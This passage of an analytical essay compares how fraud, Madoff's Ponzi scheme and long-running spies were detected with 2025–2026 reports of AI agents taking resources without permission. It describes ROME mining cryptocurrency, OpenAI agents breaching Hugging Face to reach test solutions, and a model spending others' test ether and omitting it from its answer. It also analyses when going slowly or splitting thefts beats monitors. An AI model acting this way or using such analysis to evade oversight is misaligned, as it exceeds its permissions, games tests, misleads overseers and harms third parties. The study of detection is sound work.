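Other measures of misconduct gave detection rates between 29% and 52%. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate, which combines the corrected accounts with frauds exposed by auditors, is 33% (95% confidence interval 24–45%), so about two thirds of corporate fraud normally goes undetected. The undetected share is probably higher, because even intense scrutiny misses some fraud. If that scrutiny had exposed only 80% of the fraud among Andersen's former clients, the usual detection rate would be 26%.

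The method would fail if Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest. Dyck and colleagues compared them with other companies on eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000, and found no sign that they were. They repeated the analysis for 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no significant difference between the two groups. If the scrutiny had only brought discoveries forward, former Andersen clients should have had fewer frauds left to find by then. However, the samples are small. Auditors exposed only 21 frauds in the main period.

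In an average year, about 3.4% of large US companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by the detection rate of 33% suggests that about 10% were committing fraud, detected or not, with a range of 7–14%. These are alleged frauds, since companies nearly always settle such cases before a verdict.

The estimate of one third doesn't apply directly to ACFE's cases, because Dyck and colleagues studied companies that misled their investors, not employees who stole from their employers. It also doesn't show how fast the undetected frauds were growing. The tradeoff would be strong if most of them were small and slow. But if they resembled the frauds that came to light, their perpetrators escaped detection more through luck and weak oversight than through caution.

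### The returns that Madoff reported

Bernard Madoff's fraud was large and fast, but it lasted far longer than nearly all of ACFE's cases. Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Its starting date is disputed. Courthouse News reported that the SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, told the US Senate that the agency would have had an "excellent chance" of uncovering the fraud in 1992 if it had asked Madoff for records. Madoff confessed in December 2008, so the scheme lasted at least sixteen years.

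Harry Markopolos, a fraud investigator who repeatedly warned the SEC about Madoff, testified that the scheme grew from $7 billion in 2000 to $50 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whistleblower says SEC ‘roars like a lion, bites like a flea’* (2009). That is about 28% a year, or roughly $450 million a month. Much of this growth was invented profit that existed only on clients' statements, but the scheme grew quickly by any measure.

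Only Madoff's reported returns were steady. Markopolos said he saw within five minutes that something was wrong, because a chart of Madoff's performance rose in a straight line. According to Time, Madoff reported losses in only three of 87 months, while the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell in 28. If Madoff's chance of a loss each month had matched the index's, and the months were independent, the probability of three or fewer losses would have been about one in 40 billion.

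A cautious fund might really lose money less often than the index. If its chance of a loss were 10% a month, it would have a 2% chance of reporting three or fewer losing months out of 87. So the smooth returns, like the steady prices of cartels, did not prove fraud by themselves. Markopolos had stronger evidence from the options market. Madoff claimed to follow a strategy that relied on options, but not enough of the right options existed for a fund of that size.

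### Alarms without an investigation

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* counts six substantive complaints to the agency between June 1992 and December 2008. Markopolos submitted several versions of his complaint, including one titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" that listed about 30 warning signs. The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations, none of them thorough.

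In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*. The staff caught him in contradictions but did not follow them up. In 2006, he attributed his returns to his "gut feel" for the market, and the SEC still took him at his word.

The SEC Office of Inspector General hired outside experts to find out what the examiners should have done in those two examinations. Its *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) describes teams that lacked the expertise to recognise fraud and didn't understand how Madoff's supposed trades worked. They didn't contact his clients to check what he told them. One team believed it might be legally liable if it contacted the funds that sent him money.

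Most importantly, neither team compared Madoff's figures with an independent source. The experts compared the share trades on one client fund's statements for four trading days in March 2005 with the volume that his firm had officially settled. They also compared the shares that client funds supposedly owned with his firm's holdings at the central depository. They concluded that such checks would probably have exposed the fictitious trades. Because the checks compared what Madoff claimed to hold with what was there, they needed no long record or cumulative test, and their results would not have depended on how slowly he had built up the claim.

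The Madoff case also shows why a detection hazard depends on both the chance that something raises an alarm and the chance that the resulting inquiry finds the fraud. The SEC held five inquiries. If each had independently had a 50% chance of finding the fraud, the scheme would have had a 3% chance of surviving all five, compared with 59% if each inquiry had had a 10% chance. More warnings would have helped little unless the SEC had also improved its investigations.

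### The withdrawals of 2008

During the 2008 financial crisis, Madoff's clients asked to withdraw more money than he had. Most suspected nothing and just needed cash. He confessed that December, and the SEC and federal prosecutors charged him on the 11th. He pleaded guilty the following March and was sentenced to 150 years in prison.

A Ponzi scheme is especially vulnerable to such a shock because clients can ask to withdraw the profits it invented. If a scheme holds $1 in cash for every $20 on its statements, it fails as soon as withdrawals exceed new deposits by more than 5% of the stated balances. An employee who steals cash would not fail in this way because he owes nothing to investors, though a crisis could still lead a struggling employer to go through its accounts.

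The 2008 financial crisis was unrelated to how fast Madoff had been taking money, so taking it more slowly would only have exposed him to the risk of a crisis for more years.

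## Spies who stayed in place for decades

Some spies have avoided arrest for much longer than Madoff did. Victor Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador, pleaded guilty in 2024 to acting as an agent of Cuba. Salomon and Mustian report in *Former US ambassador sentenced to 15 years in prison* that prosecutors traced his secret work back to 1981, some 42 years before his arrest.

Spies have an advantage over most thieves, because a document stays in the safe after someone copies it. When someone steals plutonium from a plant, the plant's material balance comes up short by the amount stolen. An intelligence agency has no such balance for its secrets, so a spy who copies ten times as many documents may leave no larger discrepancy.

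### Four careers

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to the Soviet Union and then to Russia from April 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes a fast start. Ames asked for $50,000 and received it on 17 May 1985. On 13 June he handed over several pounds of documents that identified more than ten top-level sources of the CIA and FBI. CIA officials knew of no other meeting at which the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had received so much sensitive material. The FBI later identified more than 14 meetings up to July 1986, about one a month.

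He continued to deliver large quantities of documents during a three-year posting to Rome. After he returned to Washington in 1989, he mostly exchanged packages with his handlers without meeting them, and saw them abroad about once a year. The KGB had designed this arrangement for security, but it limited how many documents he could deliver and how much cash he could receive.

Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow while working at the FBI. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he began in November 1979, three years after joining, and was arrested in February 2001, two months before he had to retire. He stopped spying from 1981 to 1985 and again from 1991 to 1999, so he was active for less than half of those 21 years. He gave Moscow American plans for nuclear war, details of new weapons technology and information about active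 espionage cases. Moscow paid him more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds.

The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) is about Ana Montes, an analyst at the US military's Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba from 1985 until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. She gave Cuba the identities of undercover officers. She opposed American policy in Latin America and accepted little money beyond her expenses.

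Rocha served on the National Security Council in 1994 and 1995 and was ambassador to Bolivia from 2000 to 2002, according to the Justice Department. The FBI sent an undercover employee to meet him before arresting him. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, and DW's *US ex-ambassador sentenced for Cuban espionage* (2024) reports that he must also pay a $500,000 fine. WLRN's *Manuel Rocha sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024) notes that his plea agreement left many questions unanswered. Rocha lasted the longest of the four, but prosecutors have not said publicly what he gave Cuba or how often, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether he worked slowly.

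### How money exposed Ames

Ames carried documents out of CIA headquarters in bags, which the agency no longer inspected. His spending was much easier to notice. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he spent at least $1,397,300, or about $13,600 a month, while his take-home pay came to $336,164, or about $3,300 a month. In August 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, nearly 14 years' take-home pay.

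His deposits could also be matched to his contacts with his handlers. CIA investigators made the connection in 1992, when they found that earlier deposits had followed his lunches with a Soviet embassy official. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gives later examples:

| Contact | Deposits afterwards |
|---|---|
| Meeting in Caracas, October 1992 | $86,700 in twelve deposits |
| Package of cash, 30 May 1993 | about $22,800, 1–7 June |
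| Package of cash, July 1993 | about $16,500, 20 July–4 August |
| Meeting in Bogotá, 1 November 1993 | about $43,200, 3–10 November |

If similar deposits followed one in ten randomly chosen dates, they would follow all four contacts by chance only one time in 10,000. As in the search for well-timed share trades, this comparison doesn't depend on size, so smaller deposits would not have helped Ames as long as investigators could see them.

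Ames had to sell secrets for cash and then spend the cash on things he wanted. Such transactions are often more visible than the original theft because they involve other people, such as banks and sellers, who keep records that the offender can't alter. An AI that bought compute with stolen money would also have to deal with a supplier.

The committee reports that Ames may have received about $2.5 million. If he had spent it slowly, exceeding his take-home pay by only 10%, he would have used about $3,900 a year and needed more than 600 years to spend it all. In November 1993 his handlers told him that they were holding another $1.9 million for him, where American banks couldn't see it but he couldn't use it either.

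The KGB also acted on what it received by arresting the people Ames had named. By the end of 1985, the CIA division responsible for Soviet operations knew it had a serious problem, and the agency lost more than 20 operations in this period. CIA specialists would have expected the KGB to act slowly to protect its source. Ames's handlers told him they regretted the danger to him but believed their political leaders had felt they had little choice. Although Ames set the pace of his deliveries, he had no control over how quickly Moscow used the secrets.

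### Spies with little money to trace

A check on spending would probably have missed Montes, who lived on her salary, and there is no public evidence that Cuba made Rocha rich. Spies commonly gain little or no money. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, studied 150 Americans and found that 67 apparently received nothing, 39 of them because the authorities stopped them before they could pass any information. Only four may have received $1 million or more.

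Money has become less important in espionage by Americans since the Cold War. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) found that 68% of Americans who began spying in 1990 or later received no payment. Money was a motive for 28% of them, compared with 45% of those who began in the 1980s.

Financial checks also raise false alarms. In 1988 a CIA employee reported that a colleague was spending far more than their salary. The colleague had access to some of the operations the agency had lost. The inquiry took about a year and found that the money was a spouse's inheritance. Ames explained his wealth in a similar way, by letting colleagues believe that his wife came from a rich Colombian family. Some of her friends had told the CIA the same thing when it looked into her background before the marriage, but nobody checked the family's finances in Colombia.

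### What the other side knows

The government that receives stolen secrets usually has a record of the theft, even though the spy's employer may have none. Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee, probably began dealing with the KGB in January 1985. That August a KGB colonel, Vitaly Yurchenko, defected to the United States and described a source whom the CIA soon identified as Howard. Howard fled the following month. Ames was one of the three CIA officers who questioned Yurchenko, but Yurchenko apparently knew nothing about him. The two spies' fates differed that summer because of which cables Yurchenko had happened to read, not because of how fast either spy had worked.

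An old KGB file exposed Hanssen. The FBI obtained it in 2000 from a former Russian intelligence officer, and it included a recording of Hanssen's voice and a bag with his fingerprints. The material dated from his work between 1985 and 1991, so his eight-year pause afterwards did nothing to remove it. Also in 2000, details that American intelligence had learned about an unidentified Cuban agent led an investigator to Montes.

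A recipient's records can also expose someone who has stopped spying for good. Herbig describes Hassan Abujihaad, a US Navy signalman who left the service in 2002. A raid on the London home of a man who ran an extremist website turned up a disk containing the plan for a navy group's 2001 voyage. Abujihaad destroyed his own videos and emails after he heard of the man's arrest, but he couldn't destroy the disk. His former roommate also talked to investigators. The FBI arrested Abujihaad in 2007, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison for disclosing the plan.

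Suppose a foreign government's file on a spy has a 5% chance each year of reaching investigators. The chance that it stays hidden for 21 years, the length of Hanssen's career, is 34%. Pausing doesn't improve these odds, because the file exists whether or not the spy is adding to it. As with tips from colleagues, the risk is smaller for a spy who finishes sooner. The chance that the file stays hidden for three years is 86%.

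Ames admitted that he named Soviet officers working for the CIA partly because they were the people best placed to expose him. Taking more secrets at the start may have reduced the risk that they would expose him later, but it also caused the losses from which the CIA learned that something was wrong.

### How long American spies last

The four cases are famous because they are unusual. A better picture comes from a database of espionage by Americans kept by PERSEREC, a US defence research centre, from public sources. Herbig used it to study 209 people who committed espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015. The last column adds up her figures for three groups:

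| How long the espionage lasted | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 (26%) |
| Less than 1 year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 (18%) |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 (29%) |
| 5 years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 (27%) |

About 44% of the spies failed at the first attempt or finished within a year. Of the 117 who lasted longer, 61 finished in the next four years, or about 17% a year. So the risk of a spy's career ending appears to fall sharply after the first year.

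This doesn't mean that experience makes a spy safer, because careless spies may simply be caught first. Imagine that half of all spies are careless and have an 80% chance of being caught each year, while the other half are careful and have a 10% chance. The overall yearly risk would be 45% in the first year, 23% in the second and 13% in the third, even though no individual's risk had changed. The database also records how long people spied, not how long they went undiscovered, and some chose to stop. As with workplace fraud, it leaves out anyone who was never discovered.

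Of the 207 people for whom Herbig had the information, 120 volunteered to spy and 87 were recruited. In the 2002 study, the authorities stopped 36 of the 94 volunteers (38%) before they passed anything, but only 3 of the 54 recruits (6%).

Many volunteers gave themselves away when they first made contact. Some didn't realise that the FBI watched the embassies they approached. One sailor telephoned the US Secret Service and offered to sell back the code cards he had stolen, apparently because its name made him think it dealt in secrets. The people caught at this stage had a median age of 24, compared with 34 for those who passed information. Recruiters, by contrast, could take their time and choose people with good access.

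The difference between volunteers and recruits is therefore weak evidence about pace. Someone caught during the first approach has not yet started spying. The approach is a one-time risk that a spy can't reduce by taking fewer documents later.

### Patience or weak monitoring

Ames's case suggests that caution does not explain long survival, because he was careless and still lasted almost nine years. He delivered documents by the bagful, drank heavily, forgot where he was supposed to meet his handlers and bought two Jaguars within three years. In 1993 he let a superior play games on a laptop that held classified files, and the superior reported what he had seen.

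The CIA had many chances to catch Aldrich Ames sooner. During a lie detector test in May 1986, he showed a suspicious reaction when asked whether a foreign intelligence service had approached him. The examiner accepted his explanation and passed him. The FBI reviewed the charts in 1993 and concluded that nobody had ever resolved this reaction. It also saw signs of deception about disclosing secrets. In Rome, a subordinate concluded from office records that Ames was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official, but told no senior manager.

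In November 1989, a colleague who knew that Ames's wife did not come from a wealthy family reported his new house and spending. Two months later, the Treasury Department supplied records of three large cash transactions. The only investigator on the case then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over. When he came back, the CIA gave him other leads to follow. Nearly half of Ames's career as a spy came after the colleague's report.

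Heavy drinking and unexplained spending were not confined to spies, which made spies harder for the investigators to identify. In a related inquiry into one CIA office, an investigator reviewed 90 employees and found ten suspects, but complained that there were "so many problem personalities...that no one stands out". The Senate committee still blamed the CIA for "gross negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts CIA Over Ames Case* (1994).

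The FBI did little better with Hanssen. The Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *New Report on FBI Spy Case* criticises the bureau for not taking his "obvious and repeated security violations" seriously. Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier* quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the defects in the FBI's security programme were "the product of decades of neglect". Routine screening failed in other cases too. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six Americans who were screened while they were spying and kept their security clearances.

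Ames didn't know how much danger he was in. In March 1993, more than three years after his colleague had reported him, he wrote to his handlers that he had "no indications that anything is wrong or suspected". Models of patient offenders usually assume that the offender knows roughly how risk depends on pace. Ames lacked that knowledge, so he could not have used it to slow down at the right time.

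If weak monitoring explains much of this survival, long careers should become rarer as monitoring improves. This fits the PERSEREC data, in which the share of spies who lasted at least five years fell from 37% among those who began before 1980 to 26% among those who began in the 1980s and 18% among those who began later. But part of the fall may occur because the data end in 2015. Anyone who began after 2010 could not have completed five years by then, and undiscovered spies are missing from every group. Rocha, for example, would have belonged to the 1980s group, but he was still free when the study came out in 2017.

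## AI agents that took resources without permission

AI developers can store every command an agent runs and often the reasoning it wrote beforehand, a far better record than the CIA kept of Aldrich Ames. In 2025 and 2026, developers learned from such records that agents had taken computing power, money or access without permission. The agents acted quickly, but the developers sometimes took months to notice.

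### Mining on the training servers

ROME is an agent that writes and runs software. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained it partly by reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat behaviour that led to success on earlier tasks. It worked in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to stop an agent from affecting other machines.

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers a team was using to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the times of the alerts with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic consistently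 coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The team also found in the agent's logs that the agent had started the relevant steps itself. In one episode, the agent had also opened a remote connection to an outside address.

The team doesn't report how much computing power went into mining, how many coins were mined or when the first violation occurred, so the pace of accumulation and the delay before discovery are unknown. The discovery came from a firewall that checked for kinds of traffic a training server has no reason to send, so even a small amount could raise an alarm. Measuring the missing compute would probably have been harder. The team explains elsewhere in the paper that many processors sit partly idle while the slowest attempts at a task finish, and a little mining could go unnoticed in that variation. Matching the alerts to the agent's activity didn't depend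 on amounts either, just as investigators could match Ames's deposits to his meetings whatever the size of the deposits.

The team calls the mining and the remote connection "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, since no task asked for or required either one. The word "instrumental" is doubtful for the mining, because a round of attempts may last only hundreds of seconds, which leaves an agent little time to earn coins and spend them. Reinforcement learning can preserve useless habits that happen to accompany success, and a model can also repeat commands from its training text. In either case the mining would be a side effect, but not evidence that the agent had a goal of acquiring resources.

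It is also uncertain whether the agent came up with the idea of mining. The team built practice tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and outside code sometimes contains hidden mining software. An agent that ran such code would produce the same traffic. The team says the agent took the initiative, which is evidence against this explanation, but the paper only summarises the logs. Mining software needs an account to pay coins into, and knowing which account was used would help settle the question, but the team doesn't identify one.

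### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its systems during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had removed the guardrails that normally limit such attacks, and that the models had correctly worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models took part and that an unreleased research model was the main driver.

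*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the link blogger skybrian, quotes the company's own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July (UTC), an average of roughly 160 an hour. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the investigation described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), so the speed came partly from many copies acting at once. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

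Most of the recorded actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a potentially destructive command to the company's cloud services, it asked for a simulation instead of the real action. This caution about causing damage didn't slow the attack.

OpenAI first said that the models were trying to obtain the test's solutions. METR later published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's summary of the findings, the agents used their message board to work out how to get past the test. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets rather than anything a human attacker could sell.

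Sources disagree about when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, writes that the agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July and lost their access on 13 July. If both are right, the company detected the attack on 11 July. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI's AI Model Launches Unprecedented Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026) dates the detection to 13 July. On either date, the company noticed within about two days of the agents reaching those systems. According to Scientific American, the company said its own AI played an integral part in detecting and investigating the breach.

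A slower attack might have lasted longer if the number of actions set off the first alarm, but slowing down would have helped much less if a single forbidden action set it off.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not confirm its models' involvement until 20 July, 11 days after the first recorded action, even though the agents were running on its own systems. OpenAI writes that agents had already found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet during training runs in May and June, although the company had not enabled either in many of their environments. An internal team had noticed some of this by late May, about eight weeks before the company traced the attack to its own models. As with the SEC and Madoff, people saw warning signs but did not investigate them thoroughly enough.

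OpenAI argues in its technical report on the incident that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. That is plausible, but the claim would be more informative with a false-alarm rate, because designing an alarm for a past attack is easier than finding a new one among millions of harmless sessions.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the evidence about May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself rather than from independent investigators.

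### One payment in worthless tokens

An OpenAI model acted on a far smaller scale when it spent someone else's test ether on 26 June 2026. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the model, which was still in training, had to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and install programs on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Installing them requires a fee in test ether, which has no monetary value. OpenAI had supplied no funds and had not given the model permission to use any it found.

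After failing to get free tokens from the usual sources, the model checked 362 accounts whose access details were already public and found one with just enough to cover the fee. It briefly considered whether using the money was ethical, decided that the tokens were "effectively abandoned" and paid the fee with them. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* reports that the model's final response didn't mention the account or the payment.

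The model took the tokens once and spent them immediately, so a monitor had no rate of acquisition to measure. The account's owner also had little reason to check it, because the tokens were worthless. OpenAI found the payment 91 days later, on 25 September, when it reviewed the activity of older models. The delay reflects OpenAI's monitoring more than the model's skill at hiding, because the model had already finished its task and its reasoning about the theft was in the log the whole time.

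Leaving the payment out of the final response would mislead anyone who read only that response, but the model may not have been trying to hide it. Intent would be easier to establish if the model had written that it meant to keep the payment secret, but the reasoning quoted by Protos and Tom's Guide shows no such intention.

OpenAI has since added safeguards to keep models in such tasks off the live internet, and an alarm that alerts its security staff if a model gets through. Like Alibaba Cloud's firewall, the alarm responds to the kind of activity rather than its scale, so it could catch a single small theft.

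### No sign of saving up

None of these agents followed a patient plan to accumulate resources. The model that took test ether used it immediately to finish its task, and the agents at Hugging Face were trying to get past a test. Only ROME's mining could have produced something worth saving, and its developers don't report that it kept or spent any coins.

The closest thing to accumulated resources was some access that outlasted the agents that obtained it. Axios reports that in a separate test, another OpenAI model found credentials left behind by earlier agents and used them to give itself administrator rights. There is no evidence that the earlier agents left the credentials for that purpose. Still, a developer that handles each incident separately could miss access that passes from one agent to the next.

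The incidents only weakly support the speed–stealth tradeoff. Hugging Face noticed the fast, large attack on it within days, whereas the single payment in test ether took three months to discover. But Hugging Face was protecting working systems, and apparently nobody was watching the ether account, so the difference in monitoring alone could explain the difference in delay.

### Searching the logs later

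Look-back detection may be especially useful against AI agents because their developers can record so much of their activity. After the mining incident, ROME's developers gathered the logs from their entire dataset to look for other unsafe behaviour. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six more cases alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered at least three of them on 25 May. That suggests a search of old records, since live alarms would be unlikely to find three unrelated cases on the same day.

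In one of those three cases, a model answering a question about lakes uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a very similar upload from October 2025. If the two descriptions refer to the same incident, OpenAI took about seven months to find it. The newspaper says Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened.

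Like an insider who trades on many takeovers, an agent that takes a little at a time leaves more separate acts for reviewers to find. Suppose that a review has an independent 2% chance of recognising each improper act:

| Improper acts in the logs | Chance that the review finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

For an agent that wants a total of G and takes r each time, the expected number of acts that the review recognises is

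G × q(r) / r

where q(r) is the chance of recognising an act of that size. As with the hazard per unit taken, splitting the theft helps the agent only if q falls by a larger proportion than r does. If reviewers look for things that are improper at any size, such as a payment from an account the agent doesn't own, q hardly depends on r and splitting the theft makes discovery more likely.

The chances of detecting each theft are probably not independent in practice, because a review that fails to recognise one kind of theft may miss all 200 examples of it. But reviewers can search the same logs again with better tools, and the agent can't reduce that risk by stopping, just as Hanssen couldn't remove the old KGB file by pausing. Stored logs also allow penalties for past thefts, like the damages a cartel has to pay.

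All this depends on how long the developer keeps its logs. With a 90-day limit, the record of the test-ether payment would have been deleted on 24 September, the day before OpenAI found it.

Developers also have to decide which logs to read. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to find misbehaviour from the way users respond. For example, a user's complaint that a file has disappeared shows the reviewer where to look. But an agent in training has no such users, and an agent that takes resources from a stranger may give its own user no reason to complain.

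Outsiders can also search old records if the conduct left public traces. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had made about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, an almost abandoned German website for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) explains that the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history and linked the posts to OpenAI's agents. The day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

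The agents took the use of a website rather than money, but their activity far exceeded the site's norm of only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Its moderators began deleting pages in June, according to Fortune (2026), and one agent responded by telling the others how to carry on. The posts stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. The public learned about the activity only because outsiders went through the edit history about three months after the deletions began.

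### What public reports can reveal

Public lists of incidents depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources. Of these, 21 come from reports Anthropic published alongside its models, and the other three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that published nothing would look safer on such a list, regardless of what its agents had done.

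To avoid relying on developers, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched posts on the social network X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted related behaviour that was either misaligned or covert but not necessarily both. They collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation. An inexpensive AI model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant. A more capable one, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in the rest from 0 to 9. The researchers kept the posts that scored at least 5 and merged those describing the same incident:

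| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| After the first screening | 183,420 |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Most of the 698 incidents only just qualified, with 516 scoring 5, one scoring 8 and none scoring 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a widely used piece of software. In some of the other incidents, agents took access or services. One agent took over another agent's account after its operator revoked its access to a chat service. Another agent, assigned to create a demonstration account, gave that account a paid subscription without permission. The study found no catastrophic incidents.

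The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so a general rise in discussion of scheming doesn't fully explain the growth. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't conclude that AI models became more inclined to scheme, because people were also using more agents and may have become more likely to post good evidence of what went wrong. To estimate how often agents misbehave, the researchers would need to know how many times agents could have misbehaved but didn't.

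The count is also sensitive to the false-alarm rate. More than 182,000 posts passed the first screening but scored below 5. If the number of posts the scoring model wrongly accepted equaled 0.2% of that total, about 365 of the 895 reports, or two fifths, would be false. On a sample of 52 posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 52 posts are too few to show whether the error rate is 0.2% or 2%. Some transcripts may also be fake, and many apparent cases of scheming could be ordinary mistakes.

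The study's most important limitation for covert accumulation is that it includes only behaviour that somebody noticed and posted about. It will probably include an agent that deletes a user's files but miss one that quietly diverts a little compute each month. The study can therefore show that agents sometimes take things without permission, but finding few large thefts in it would be poor evidence that none are happening.

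*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) considers a wider range of public evidence. It draws on earlier research and anonymous interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and the monitoring of nuclear proliferation. It covers both an agent that escapes and acquires resources by itself and an agent that an organisation legitimately deployed but that gradually goes beyond what its operators intended. It identifies 12 kinds of observable trace and rates each for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it could reveal.

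Bollinger's team rated five of the 12 traces highly for what they could reveal, but rated only two of those five as highly feasible to monitor. One is users' reports of troubling AI behaviour, the kind of evidence that *Scheming in the wild* collects. The other is work that goes far beyond what a task needs or is far too sophisticated for its apparent purpose. Shaffer Shane advised Bollinger's team, so the high rating for users' reports is not fully independent support for *Scheming in the wild*.

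Continuous activity at a speed no human could match was the only trace rated low for what it could reveal, because an agent can easily imitate a human pace. This is a problem for any monitor that relies on speed alone.

Bollinger and colleagues are more optimistic about detecting an agent through the computing power it needs just to keep running. An agent that depends on one of the most capable models has to send each step of its reasoning through one of a small number of cloud providers. They consider this the most reliable structural point of detection currently available. It could create a risk of detection that doesn't depend on how much the agent takes. However, the provider would still have to distinguish the agent's traffic from that of millions of ordinary customers, and an agent running entirely on local machines would produce no such traffic.

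Bollinger and colleagues have not validated their methods on real incidents, because they know of no confirmed loss of control. They also write that people using public sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, since developers and cloud providers hold much of the most useful evidence.

Their interviews also suggest that when an organisation has chosen to use an agent, its operators check the agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, and lose track of what it has done. The chance of detecting the agent in any given period would then fall over time, even if it did nothing to hide.

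## What the cases share and where an AI differs

Nuclear inspectors, auditors and counterintelligence officers look for different kinds of evidence, so going slowly protects some offenders much better than others. The table compares what led to discovery in each case and how long it took:

| Case | What was gathered | What detection responded to | Time to discovery | Did going slower help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
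| Nuclear material | Plutonium or uranium | Amount per period, or a running total | In the worked example, 2 months for a fast loss and 34 for one a quarter as fast | Yes, but against a running total the hidden amount grows only with the square root of time |
| Cartels | Overcharges | Price changes, price levels, complaints and confessions | Usually years, and often never | Probably, if customers compare each price only with the last |
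| Insider trading | Trading profits | Unusual volume before news, or an account's record of well-timed trades | Most cases never reach court | Yes against searches by volume, no against searches by account |
| Workplace fraud | Money | Mostly the number of people able to notice | Median of 12 months | No clear sign |
| Madoff | Clients' money | Complaints, then withdrawals during a crisis | At least 16 years | No, more time meant more exposure to a crisis |
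| Espionage | Secrets | Spending, defectors and old files | About 9 to 42 years in four famous cases | Little evidence, and pauses left the old files in place |
| AI agents, 2025–2026 | Compute, access and test tokens | Forbidden kinds of activity, and stored logs | Days to months | Unknown, because none went slowly |

The times to discovery don't measure how well moving slowly avoids detection, because they come mostly from offenders who got caught, and some, such as Ames, faced much weaker monitoring than others.

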